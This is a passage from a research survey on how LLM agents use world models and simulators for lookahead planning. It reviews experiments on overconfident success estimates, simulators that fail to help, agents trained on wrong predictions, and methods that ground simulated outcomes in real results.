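An optimistic prediction harms an agent only if the agent acts on it. Some researchers test for this harm by asking a model to estimate its chance of success and make a decision, then checking whether inflated estimates lead to bad decisions. Others give an agent a simulator and compare its success rate with and without the simulator. This test is closer to real lookahead, but the success rate can change for many reasons besides optimism.

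### Decisions based on inflated estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how language models decide when failure costs money. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. All earlier contracts stayed in its prompt.

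The contracts came from two pools: 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved, and 193 that every one had failed. The researchers ran all 512 orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts were solvable overall and a model that accepted everything would break even. The average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts the model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. The second share is a false-success rate for decisions, but the models estimated their chances from the task description alone, without simulating anything.

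All the models overestimated their chances, but their decisions roughly followed from their estimates. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues found the estimated chance that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

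where w is the profit so far and u(w) is how much the model values having it. Solving this for each w in turn gives the model's whole utility function. For every model, utility rose with profit, as it should for a rational decision-maker, and every model was risk-averse. If a lost dollar counts three times as much as a gained one, for example, the threshold is 75%.

This test of rationality is fairly lenient, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same decisions they then used the thresholds to explain. A very low threshold would fit any model that accepts almost everything, whatever its reasons. The result is still decent evidence that the models lost money because their estimates were too high, not because they ignored them.

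Some models learned from failure. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were much more profitable by the ninth contract than at the first. By the fifth, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so general capability doesn't fully explain which models learned.

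Most of the models that improved were hardly better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. They earned more because they accepted fewer contracts. Their estimates of success fell much less than their acceptance rates, and each model's average estimate stayed above 50%. A small drop in the estimates can greatly reduce acceptances if many estimates lie just above the threshold. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included instructions to treat an earlier failure as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful. The experiment doesn't show what the models would have learned from failure without that advice.

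In another experiment, five OpenAI models and five Claude models tried to fix software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each bug. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on bugs they went on to fix, so at first their estimates got better at separating successes from failures. Their confidence then gradually rose on the other bugs too, and by the late steps their estimates separated the two less well than at the start. Models with a reasoning mode were no better. An agent that relied on such estimates to decide when to give up would become less likely to stop as a failing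 attempt went on.

### Accurate predictions that agents could not use

If inflated estimates lead to bad decisions, an accurate simulator might improve those decisions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tests this with nine models that read images as well as text. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating 3D scenes, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Each model attempted the tasks without the simulator and then with the option of using it.

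| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

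The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 percentage points. The usage figures imply 684 episodes per model, so a difference of less than about 5 points could be chance for any one model. However, six of the nine models did worse, and none gained more than 2 points. The abstract also reports that some agents used the simulator less than 1% of the time, but this was mainly on a separate set of questions about images, where a video generator supplied the imagined views. GPT-5 never used the simulator on these questions, and accuracy hardly changed for any model.

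The researchers put misuse of the predictions at about 15% and mainly blame the agents, which they say simulate the wrong things, misread the results, or fail to turn the results into steady progress. GPT-4o labelled the individual cases, and in the agent tasks the most common problems were repeating the same actions and repeatedly replanning. Episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though difficult tasks could cause both the extra calls and the failures. But when the researchers required agents to simulate every action before taking it, performance fell further, which suggests that the simulation itself hurt performance.

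The paper also reports that on the image questions, agents mostly used the simulator to confirm an answer they already had, which could make optimism worse. If the answer was wrong, their request could produce a plausible picture that supported it. The paper suggests simulating several competing answers and comparing them instead.

This trial measured only total success. The simulator made no false predictions in the agent tasks, so those tasks can't show the effect of false predictions. They do show that lookahead can make an agent perform worse for reasons unrelated to optimism.

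*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) reports a similar result for agents that operate desktop software. At each step, a model proposed three actions and a judge (the same model with a different prompt) picked one. The judge received the proposals alone, the proposals with text predictions of their results, or the proposals with real screenshots of their results. To get the screenshots, the researchers saved the state of the virtual computer, ran each proposed action, and restored the saved state.

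They also varied whether the agent had a tutorial for its task. They checked 110 of the tutorials for everyday software by following them through to completion, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 with web search. These are the results on the 360 everyday tasks with the model Qwen3-VL-32B, with limits of 15 and 50 steps:

| What the judge saw | No tutorial, 15 steps | No tutorial, 50 steps | Tutorial, 15 steps | Tutorial, 50 steps |
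|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | 43.8% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| WebDreamer text, one step ahead | 41.4% | 47.0% | not tested | not tested |
| WebDreamer text, two steps ahead | 40.1% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| R-WoM text, one step ahead | 44.2% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| R-WoM text, two steps ahead | 44.9% | 49.4% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 44.7% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 57.5% |
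| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 48.0% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 57.7% |

Tutorials raised the success rate of the agent with a judge by 8 to 10 points, more than lookahead did. Seeing two steps ahead added 3 to 4 points when the agent had no tutorial, but even real screenshots of future states added almost nothing when it had one. On 169 tasks in scientific software, which the models probably knew less well, tutorials raised the success rate by 22 points, and real screenshots again made no significant difference.

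Nguyen and colleagues then had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had real screenshots. The most common fault was misjudging whether the task was complete. For example, the judge sometimes took an unfinished task for a finished one and chose the action that ended the run. Even a perfect simulator therefore doesn't remove optimism if the judge is too lenient. The classification doesn't give a rate for these false successes or compare them with the opposite error, in which an agent keeps working on a finished task. The trial's main measure was total success.

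These results may not generalize far, because all three models came from the Qwen family and the judges had no training in reading predicted results. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Tang and colleagues, in which a world model that predicted screens through code added little for agents that already had a well-trained judge.

### Simulators that make mistakes

The desktop trial also gives a rough estimate of how much prediction errors hurt performance. The judge was the same in each row of the table, so the gap between results with real screenshots and with predicted text reflects errors in the text, along with whatever a screenshot conveys better than words. With tutorials and a limit of 50 steps, the gap was 3.5 points when the agent looked one step ahead and 6.2 points when it looked two steps ahead. R-WoM, which uses tutorials both to predict results and to judge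 them, did no better than the judge without any predictions. When only the judge and simulator had the tutorial, R-WoM's results were weak, which the researchers attributed to hallucinated content in the predictions.

The trial's version of WebDreamer, adapted for desktop software, scored 2.4 to 3.7 points lower than the judge alone at 15 steps and about the same at 50. Both WebDreamer and R-WoM used text predictions from an untrained simulator. But the trial measured only success rates for the two methods, so it doesn't show whether the harmful predictions were too optimistic, too pessimistic or irrelevant.

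A trained simulator can look much better. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses at each step how many steps ahead to imagine, from zero up to a limit between three and eight, depending on the benchmark. The agent and a language model fine-tuned as a world model then write out one imagined path of that length. The agent reviews the path for progress and conflicts before choosing its real action. It uses lookahead to revise a single plan, whereas WebDreamer ranks several.

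In one version the agent itself has no extra training. In the other, it learns when to look ahead through reinforcement learning, with this reward for each step:

r = r_env − λ_K K − λ_step

Here r_env is the reward from the task, K is the number of imagined steps, and the two λ terms are small penalties for looking ahead and for taking more steps. With Qwen3-8B on 140 ALFWorld tasks, the version without agent training succeeded 41.4% of the time. The best agent that used similar computation but no world model, which generated several actions and picked one, succeeded 36.4% of the time. The trained version reached 88.6%, against 78.1% for the best trained agent without a world model. With only 140 tasks, the 5-point difference could be due to chance, but the 10-point difference probably isn't.

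The gains can't be attributed to lookahead alone, because the world model had trained on expert demonstrations from the same benchmark and could pass on knowledge that an ordinary prompted agent lacked, such as which commands work. When Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the world model without fine-tuning it, the version without agent training did noticeably worse. The improvement was also uneven. Compared with ReAct, a standard agent that alternates reasoning and acting, this version solved 31 more tasks, 27 of which only required finding one or two objects and putting them somewhere. On tasks that involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object, it solved 13 of 68, and ReAct solved 11.

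Reinforcement learning seems to account for much of the benefit in the trained version. Without it, success on ALFWorld fell from 88.6% to 71.4%, about the same as the 70.7% of an agent that had only imitated expert demonstrations and never looked ahead. Practice on real tasks may have helped in ways unrelated to lookahead. A fairer comparison would give the same reinforcement training to an agent that never looks ahead.

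Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the simulations by extracting simple facts from the predicted and real states and scoring the overlap. Accuracy declined with each further imagined step. When the agent always looked the same distance ahead, success was highest at three steps. These results support varying the depth. However, the measure treats an invented fact, such as a file that doesn't exist, the same as a missing one, so it's unclear from the results whether the remaining errors were false successes.

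### Agents that trained on wrong predictions

Imagine-then-Plan is based on the assumption that better predictions lead to better actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in training. In one common method, a language model reads the situation and an action, predicts the next observation, and is rewarded for how closely its prediction matches the real one. It then works as an ordinary agent. Agents trained this way usually improve, and the common explanation is that they have learned how the environment works.

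To check, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same way with wrong targets. They replaced the real next observation with a real observation from some other moment, so the model learned to predict plausible text that didn't follow from the action. In another version, each reward was a coin flip. These are the results on ALFWorld, with and without a list of valid actions in the agent's prompt:

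| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success in one attempt, with list | Success in one attempt, without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Real next observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Compared with correct training, mismatched training cut prediction accuracy by almost 30 points but success with the list by less than 3. The model with mismatched training predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. Without the list, it also succeeded more often than the model with correct training. Another training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the next observation, gave a similar result. On ScienceWorld, mismatched targets cut accuracy from 71.7% to 10.1%, but success was under 2% in all conditions, which is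 too low to show much.

Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than accurate prediction. All the trained agents spent less time in loops. With the list, the untrained agent spent 25% of its steps repeating the same cycle, compared with 2% to 3% for the three trained agents in the table. The trained agents also weighed alternative actions more often. Random rewards had both effects, so neither required knowledge of the environment.

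The researchers also compared the agents at 710 fixed points in the tasks. The model with correct training favoured the true next observation over a false one far more strongly than the model with mismatched training did, but after reasoning, the two chose much the same actions. In one run, a mismatched agent that had to heat an apple wrongly predicted in its reasoning that the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't in it, and it considered the stove. It tried the microwave anyway, which worked, and finished the task, so the false prediction of failure didn't affect its decision.

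This evidence suggests that more accurate predictions don't automatically produce better actions, but it doesn't show that errors are harmless to an agent that uses lookahead. The agents in the audit didn't compare several predicted outcomes and choose the best, so a wrong prediction could easily go unused, whereas WebDreamer's choice depends directly on its predictions. Che and colleagues measured accuracy as well as success, but they didn't separate false successes from false failures, and the model presumably learned some of both from the mismatched targets.

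### Changing only the direction of the errors

None of these comparisons changes the direction of a simulator's errors while keeping their number fixed. A trial that did so would need an environment whose state the experimenters can save and restore, as in the desktop study. At each decision, they would run every candidate action from the saved state, and the simulator would show the agent the real results, except for a fixed share that the experimenters had falsified.

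An optimistic simulator would mostly turn real failures into successes, and a pessimistic one would mostly do the reverse. For the file move, the optimistic simulator would show the file in its new folder instead of "Permission denied". The false results should match the real ones in length, style and detail, so that the agent can't spot them by their wording. The agent, prompts and candidate actions would be the same for both simulators.

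Equal accuracy isn't quite enough, though. Simulators A and B in the earlier example were equally accurate, but A discriminated worse because more than half of the actions really succeeded. If half of the actions really succeed, the two simulators can have the same accuracy and AUROC.

Suppose the optimistic simulator has a false-success rate of 30% and a false-failure rate of 10%, and the pessimistic simulator has these rates the other way round. Both are then 80% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.8. Suppose also that the agent picks at random among the candidates that the simulator predicts will succeed, or among all of them if there are none. If the candidates' results are independent, its chance of picking an action that works is:

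| Number of candidates | Optimistic simulator | Pessimistic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 71% | 74% |
| 10 | 75% | 87% |

Whether the simulator errs toward optimism or pessimism makes no difference with two candidate actions, but a large difference with ten. With ten, either simulator almost always approves at least one action, so the agent's success depends on the share of approved actions that work. That share is 75% for the optimistic simulator and 87.5% for the pessimistic one.

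The trade-off is different for an agent that can decline to act. Suppose it has three candidate actions and acts only when the simulator predicts that one of them will succeed. With the optimistic simulator, it succeeds 70% of the time and fails 23% of the time. With the pessimistic one, it succeeds 69% of the time and fails 10% of the time. In the remaining cases it doesn't act. The two simulators are about equally useful if failures do little harm, but the pessimistic one is much better if a failure deletes a file.

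The number of candidates also affects how many decisions the trial needs. To detect the difference between 71% and 74% with the usual 80% power, the experimenters would need about 3,500 decisions with each simulator. With ten candidates, about 160 would be enough. A trial with three candidates and a few hundred single decisions could easily miss a real effect of optimism.

The result would be easier to interpret if the trial also included an agent with no simulator and an agent with a perfect one. If the perfect simulator didn't help, as in the frozen-lake and desktop trials, the agent would probably be ignoring or misreading the predictions, and a null result would be weak evidence about optimism. Recording the agent's own verdict on each simulated result would also let the experimenters distinguish a falsified success from a failure that the scorer misread.

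A second comparison could keep the number and direction of the errors the same but concentrate the false successes on one kind of action, such as writing to a folder with unknown permissions. If the earlier theory is right, this should do more damage than spreading them at random.

It is best to begin with trials of single decisions, because one wrong step in a longer simulation can invalidate every step after it. Trials on complete tasks would then test whether real feedback limits the harm from such errors. Feedback corrects false successes more reliably than false failures, so the pessimistic simulator's advantage might shrink or reverse over a whole task if most mistakes are easy to undo.

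## Experiments that ground simulations in real outcomes

Grounding ties a simulation to something outside the language model's own expectations. Trace2Env used rules recovered from traces, and the web-store rollouts started from real search results. Other researchers have corrected simulations with rules that run as code, a second predictor trained on real transitions, a growing record of what the agent's own actions did, or real runs of a few selected candidates. These sources differ in how many real interactions they use and in which false successes they can catch.

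### Rules that run as code

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulated set of tools in which an agent can rehearse a task before it touches the real ones. A rehearsal goes like this:

1. Check the call. A program compares each tool call with the tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments and outputs. It rejects calls to tools that don't exist, missing or unknown arguments, and values of the wrong type or outside the allowed range. A language model then looks for mistakes that these rules can't express, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool expects a stock ticker like AAPL.
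2. Write a response. A language model writes the tool's output from the call, the schema and the current task state.
3. Update the state. A language model revises a text record of what the calls have changed so far.
4. Judge the attempt. When the agent has finished, a language model turns the user's request into a checklist of outcomes and checks each one against the state and the calls.

If an outcome is missing, the agent receives the failed attempt with the judge's comments and tries again from the same starting state, up to three times. When an attempt passes, the program puts the attempt's list of calls before the user's message, and an agent with the real tools uses that plan as guidance for the task. If no attempt passes, the agent with the real tools works without guidance.

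In step 1, code guarantees that a call that passes is well formed, and a language model checks the call's meaning. Language models invent everything after step 1. In a test on single calls, Gecko caught every error of form and accepted every correct call. Its language model caught 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the model used.

In the file-move example, the call has valid file and folder names, so it passes. The prompt for step 2 then tells the model to return a success for any operation that creates, changes or deletes something, unless this would contradict the recorded state, and adds "do not invent conflicts". When a search asks for data that the state doesn't contain, the model has to make up realistic data instead of returning "not found". So unless the state already records that archive is read-only, the simulated move should succeed. These instructions are presumably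 there to keep the agent from trying to fix invented errors, but they make false success the default whenever an obstacle is missing from the recorded state.

Gecko can still catch mistakes in the plan itself. In one example, the agent had to create a folder named temp inside the folder document and move report.pdf into temp. The first attempt created temp beside document, the state record showed this, and the judge marked the attempt as failed.

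Zhang and colleagues also tested the judge on GPT-4o's solutions to tasks with several turns, which the benchmark's own checker had labelled as successes or failures. The judge saw each solution once with real tool responses and once with simulated ones:

| | Real responses | Simulated responses |
|---|---|---|
| False-success rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| False-failure rate | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Simulation therefore added false failures but no false successes. This is weak evidence that the simulated responses are free of optimism. The researchers don't report how many solutions failed, and there could be as few as eight, since 12.5% is one in eight. The same result would also appear if most failures came from bad plans, which the judge can spot, and few came from tools rejecting a reasonable call.

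The rehearsals did improve real performance. The table covers the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, and a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks:

| Model and tasks | Success alone | Success with Gecko | Real tool calls, alone | Real tool calls, with Gecko | Tokens, alone | Tokens, with Gecko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-turn | 61.0% | 72.0% | 7.33 | 6.69 | 30,200 | 108,700 |
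| GPT-5-mini, airline | 57.0% | 65.0% | 6.70 | 7.76 | 80,300 | 238,200 |

The method generates about three times as much language-model text but makes hardly any extra real calls. Gains for the newer GPT-5.5 were smaller, from 60.0% to 65.5% on the multi-turn tasks and from 86% to 88% on the airline tasks.

In the airline tasks, Gecko used the benchmark's real database for tools that only read data, such as looking up a customer, and simulated only the tools that change something. This removes much of the invented data at no risk. An agent asked to move a file would look up the folder's real permissions and simulate only the move. There is no comparison with a fully simulated version, so it's unclear how much the real lookups contributed.

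Removing one component at a time on the multi-turn tasks shows where the gain came from. Without the checks on calls, GPT-4o's success fell from 72.0% to 70.5%, and without the state record it fell to 68.0%. Replacing the judge with a rule that passed any attempt containing a tool call lowered success to 61.5%, almost the same as with no rehearsal. The part that code can guarantee therefore contributed little, and most of the benefit came from a language model's criticism of the plan.

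### A second predictor

Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, compare the language model's predictions with those of a small neural network that has learned from real transitions. Their method, Hybrid World-Model Planning, works on tasks that take the form of a graph. Each node is something like a subtask or a tool call, its status is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped, and the edges record which nodes depend on which. At each step:

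1. The network predicts the next state for every available action, along with the action's validity, risk and long-term value. The program puts the actions with the highest value and the highest risk into the agent's prompt, with these predictions. Song and Cai call this summary the planning skeleton.
2. The language model picks an action and names the nodes it expects to change.
3. The program compares the set of nodes that the language model expects to change, A, with the set that the network expects to change, B. Their consistency is C = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
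4. If C is low, the program describes the disagreement and asks the language model to revise its action or prediction. A middling C raises the action's estimated risk.
5. If the risk is too high, the language model sees safer options and chooses again. The program then runs the final choice.

In one prompt, the agent executes node 3 and expects nodes 3 and 7 to be completed. The network predicts a change only in node 3, so C is 0.5. According to the correction message, node 7 also depends on node 4, which is still pending, so executing node 3 could not complete node 7.

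The formula can miss optimistic predictions because it compares which nodes change and ignores what they change to. Suppose the file move is a node, and the language model predicts that it will be completed while the network predicts that it will fail. Both sets contain the same node, so C is 1 and the check passes. Only the risk estimate or the skeleton could then warn the agent. If the network instead predicts that the refused move will leave the node pending, C is 0 and the check detects the disagreement.

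The main results come from a program that imitates a language-model agent. It draws the agent's choices, errors and corrections at random, at rates fitted to five real GPT-4o-mini episodes on one of the four benchmarks. In these runs, success rose to 83.8%, from 66.8% for an agent that replans after each step, and the share of wrongly predicted node statuses fell from 20.5% to 7.9%. Part of this improvement is assumed, because the success rate of corrections is an input to the program.

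Song and Cai also ran GPT-4o-mini itself. On the four benchmarks, the agent completed every task with or without the network, so the runs can't show a benefit to planning. With the network, wrong node statuses fell from 17.6% to 3.5%, and the agent used about 20% more tokens. In a harder test on paths through a knowledge graph, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, wrong statuses fell from 88.8% to 79.7%, and token use rose by 75%. The language model could have reduced its errors just by copying the skeleton in its prompt, and no live run separates copying from the effect of the consistency check.

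Checking requires no extra real actions when the agent runs, but the network first has to learn from real transitions. Song and Cai used 500 training tasks per benchmark, with data that included the full true state after each action. Such data is much harder to collect on a live website, where an agent sees only a page.

A second predictor also helps only where its errors differ from the language model's. If α is the chance that the comparison detects a wrong prediction and β is the chance that the revision then fixes it, the error rate is multiplied by 1 − αβ, as long as revisions never spoil correct predictions. If the improvement in the live runs on the four benchmarks came from the check, αβ was about 0.8. α is close to zero where both models lack the same information, such as the permissions on a folder.

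### Records of real transitions

WorldEvolver, whose errors about the soap bottle and the light bulb came up earlier, needs no training. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from Gecko's, start with an empty memory and fill it as the agent works:

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The program adds the five closest matches from memory to the simulator's prompt, as described earlier, along with some learned rules. The simulator predicts the response.
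3. The program computes a confidence score, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the simulator gave to each token it wrote. If the score is below a threshold, the agent doesn't see the prediction.
4. The agent chooses its final action. If this differs from the draft, the simulator makes a new prediction for it.
5. The action runs, and the program stores the real result. It then breaks the predicted and real responses into simple facts, such as "apple 1 in fridge 1". If they differ, a language model writes a general rule to prevent the mistake.
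6. Each rule has a score, which rises when later observations support the rule and falls when they contradict it. Rules with a score of zero or less drop out of the prompt.

An agent with this memory would still try the file move once and fail, but the simulator's prompt for a later move into archive would probably include the refusal.

The table shows how often the predicted response matched the real one exactly, for two of the three models that they tested:

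| Memory | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Rules only | 7.5% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Past transitions only | 47.2% | 34.7% | 34.9% | 28.9% |
| Both | 52.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 29.8% |

Past transitions account for most of the improvement, and adding the rules makes a large further difference in only one column. Exact matching probably exaggerates the gain, because past transitions also show the simulator the environment's stock phrases. A measure of shared words rose less steeply, from 35 to 77 out of 100 in the first column.

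The agents benefited much less. This table shows the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in five attempts, for two types of agent, ReAct and ReflAct, which reflects on its state and goal before acting:

| Agent, model and environment | No simulator | All predictions shown | Low-confidence predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
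| ReflAct, Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 26.1% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| ReAct, Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| ReflAct, Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 42.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| ReflAct, GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 50.0% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| ReflAct, GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

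Showing the agent every prediction made it perform worse than having no simulator in four of the eight cases. Hiding low-confidence predictions was better than showing them all in every case, by about 3 points on average, and better than having no simulator in six. Many of these differences are small, given that one ScienceWorld task is worth 1.1 points. For GPT-5.4-mini, the confidence intervals with and without the simulator overlap in all four cases. The consistent improvement from hiding low-confidence predictions is modest evidence that the filter helps, but the evidence that the whole system beats an agent without lookahead is weaker.

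The filter relies on the simulator being less confident when it is wrong, but averaging over a whole response can hide doubt about the token that matters most. Suppose a predicted response has 20 tokens. The one that decides whether the move succeeds has a probability of 0.3, and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.99. The score is still 0.93. Asking separately whether the action will work would give a more useful number, though the answer might be optimistic too.

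In another test, the researchers cleared the memory before each recorded run, and exact matches fell from 52.9% to 43.9% in ALFWorld and from 51.6% to 20.7% in ScienceWorld. When they instead cleared it before each planning task but kept it across the task's five attempts, success fell by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Part of their explanation is that a wrong prediction affects success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct. This agrees with Che and colleagues' finding that agents trained on wrong predictions could still act well.

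WorldEvolver learns only from the real actions the agent takes anyway. Its memory can therefore correct a wrong prediction of success after the action fails once, but not a wrong prediction of failure that keeps the agent from trying the action.

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues store short facts instead of whole transitions. After each episode, their agent, LWM-Planner, extracts the facts that seem important for the task and keeps those that pass a check for consistency with its predictions. In the file example, one fact might be that this account can't write to archive. The agent adds the facts to the prompts that propose actions, simulate one step and estimate the value of the resulting state, and it searches several steps ahead. In tests on ALFWorld, variants of the frozen lake and a small survival game, LWM-Planner earned more total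 reward than ReAct, than an agent that writes notes on its own failures, and than search without the facts. It needs at least one real episode before it has any facts to use.

### Running the uncertain candidates

Sometimes a real run is slow or expensive but does no harm. When agents write programs to train machine-learning models, for example, each run can take hours. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict what such a program will print without running it. The model reads the program, the list of installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit. It first predicts the type of error, or that there will be none, and then the printed output, the validation score and whether the program will write a file of answers.

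The training data came from about 497,000 real runs by other agents, of which 52% crashed and 7% ran out of time. The researchers kept the failures because agents spend much of their time on faulty programs, and a simulator trained only on clean runs would be least accurate on those programs. They did not train a version without the failures for comparison.

On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, the predicted output agreed with the real one 77.9% of the time, against 41.1% for the best prompted model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A breakdown by real outcome gives some information about direction:

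| Real outcome | Programs | Correct error type, MLE-World | Correct error type, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran cleanly | 525 | 95.6% | 59.6% |
| Crashed | 1,094 | 83.7% | 58.8% |
| Ran out of time | 81 | 61.7% | 21.0% |

For a program that ran cleanly, any wrong answer from MLE-World is a prediction of failure, so its false-failure rate was 4.4%. For programs that failed, a wrong answer could be a prediction of either success or the wrong type of error, so the last two rows together give only upper limits on the false-success rate, 18% for MLE-World and 44% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek gave the wrong answer for 40% of the clean programs, presumably in many cases by predicting an error that did not occur. The prompted DeepSeek model was therefore unreliable in both directions, not simply optimistic.

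Many of the model's wrong predictions seem to come from information missing from its input. It identified all 161 syntax errors, which are visible in the code, but only half of the 26 index errors, which often depend on the data. It also had trouble predicting running time.

The agent uses these predictions to decide what to run:

1. It writes four candidate programs, the model predicts the output of each, and a selection policy settles on one program.
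2. If the predicted score would be a new best, the program runs for real, however confident the prediction is.
3. If the model predicts that the program will run out of time, the program doesn't run.
4. In all other cases, the program runs only if the model's confidence in its predicted error type is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes and 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, because failing programs usually crash within seconds and cost little to check.
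5. If the program doesn't run, the agent treats the predicted output as real when it writes the next version.

Step 2 limits the harm from optimism because the agent checks any program that appears to be the best so far, which is when a falsely high score does the most damage. The final submission also depends only on real scores. However, a false success with a middling score can still go unchecked and mislead the next revision, and a program that the model wrongly expects to time out is never run.

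Ko's group tested five selection policies on 17 tasks, with three runs each and a 12-hour limit. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile and the hours of real execution, with and without steps 2 to 5. Without those steps, every selected program ran. The agent with no world model reached the 45.4th percentile with 9.94 hours of execution.

| Policy | Percentile, no gate | Percentile, with gate | Hours, no gate | Hours, with gate |
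|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.29 | 5.68 |
| Compare programs in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.84 | 5.14 |
| Combine the candidates | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.93 | 4.77 |
| Pick the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.87 | 5.98 |
| Add a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.90 | 6.22 |

The gate cut execution time by 30% to 40% without a clear loss in quality. It used 19% less execution than a gate that skipped runs at random, with a similar final result, so the confidence scores contain useful information. The gains over the agent without a world model are less certain. Before gating, they ranged from 1.7 to 6.7 points, with standard errors of 2.5 to 4.1.

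The last policy in the table adds a bonus for programs whose outcomes the model is unsure about. This gives programs that the model underrates a chance to run, so it addresses the false failures that other methods leave in place. With all else unchanged, the policy reached the 45.4th percentile with the bonus and the 38.6th without it. But the bonus applies only to programs that the model predicts will finish normally, so it doesn't help those wrongly predicted to crash.

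The agent with the world model needs fewer real runs only because other agents had already done so many on the same tasks. The comparison favors it, since the agent without a world model had no access to the results of those runs. On three tasks absent from the training data, the world model's agreement with the real output fell to 53.3%, still above DeepSeek's 42.1%.

### Running the top-rated candidates

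The optimizer's curse suggests where to spend a limited number of real runs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used this idea to train a model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Their system, LM2LM, rewards a proposal by how much it is predicted to lower the other model's error. Testing every proposal for real would have taken about 1.15 million GPU-hours, at a cost of more than $16 million, so a second language model, GPT-6-Sol, predicts the gains. The training goes as follows:

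1. The researchers run 100 proposals for real and put the measured gains into GPT-6-Sol's prompt.
2. The proposer writes eight proposals for each situation. GPT-6-Sol predicts their gains, and reinforcement learning makes proposals with high predictions more likely.
3. At three points during training, the program takes the proposer's current proposals, removes those it has already measured, and runs the ones with the highest predictions.
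4. It adds the measured gains to GPT-6-Sol's prompt, and training continues with the updated predictions.

These three rounds used another 100 real runs. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness as picking the best simulated plan. It increases the predicted gain, which is the real gain plus the prediction error, without distinguishing between the two, so over time the proposer writes more of whatever GPT-6-Sol overrates.

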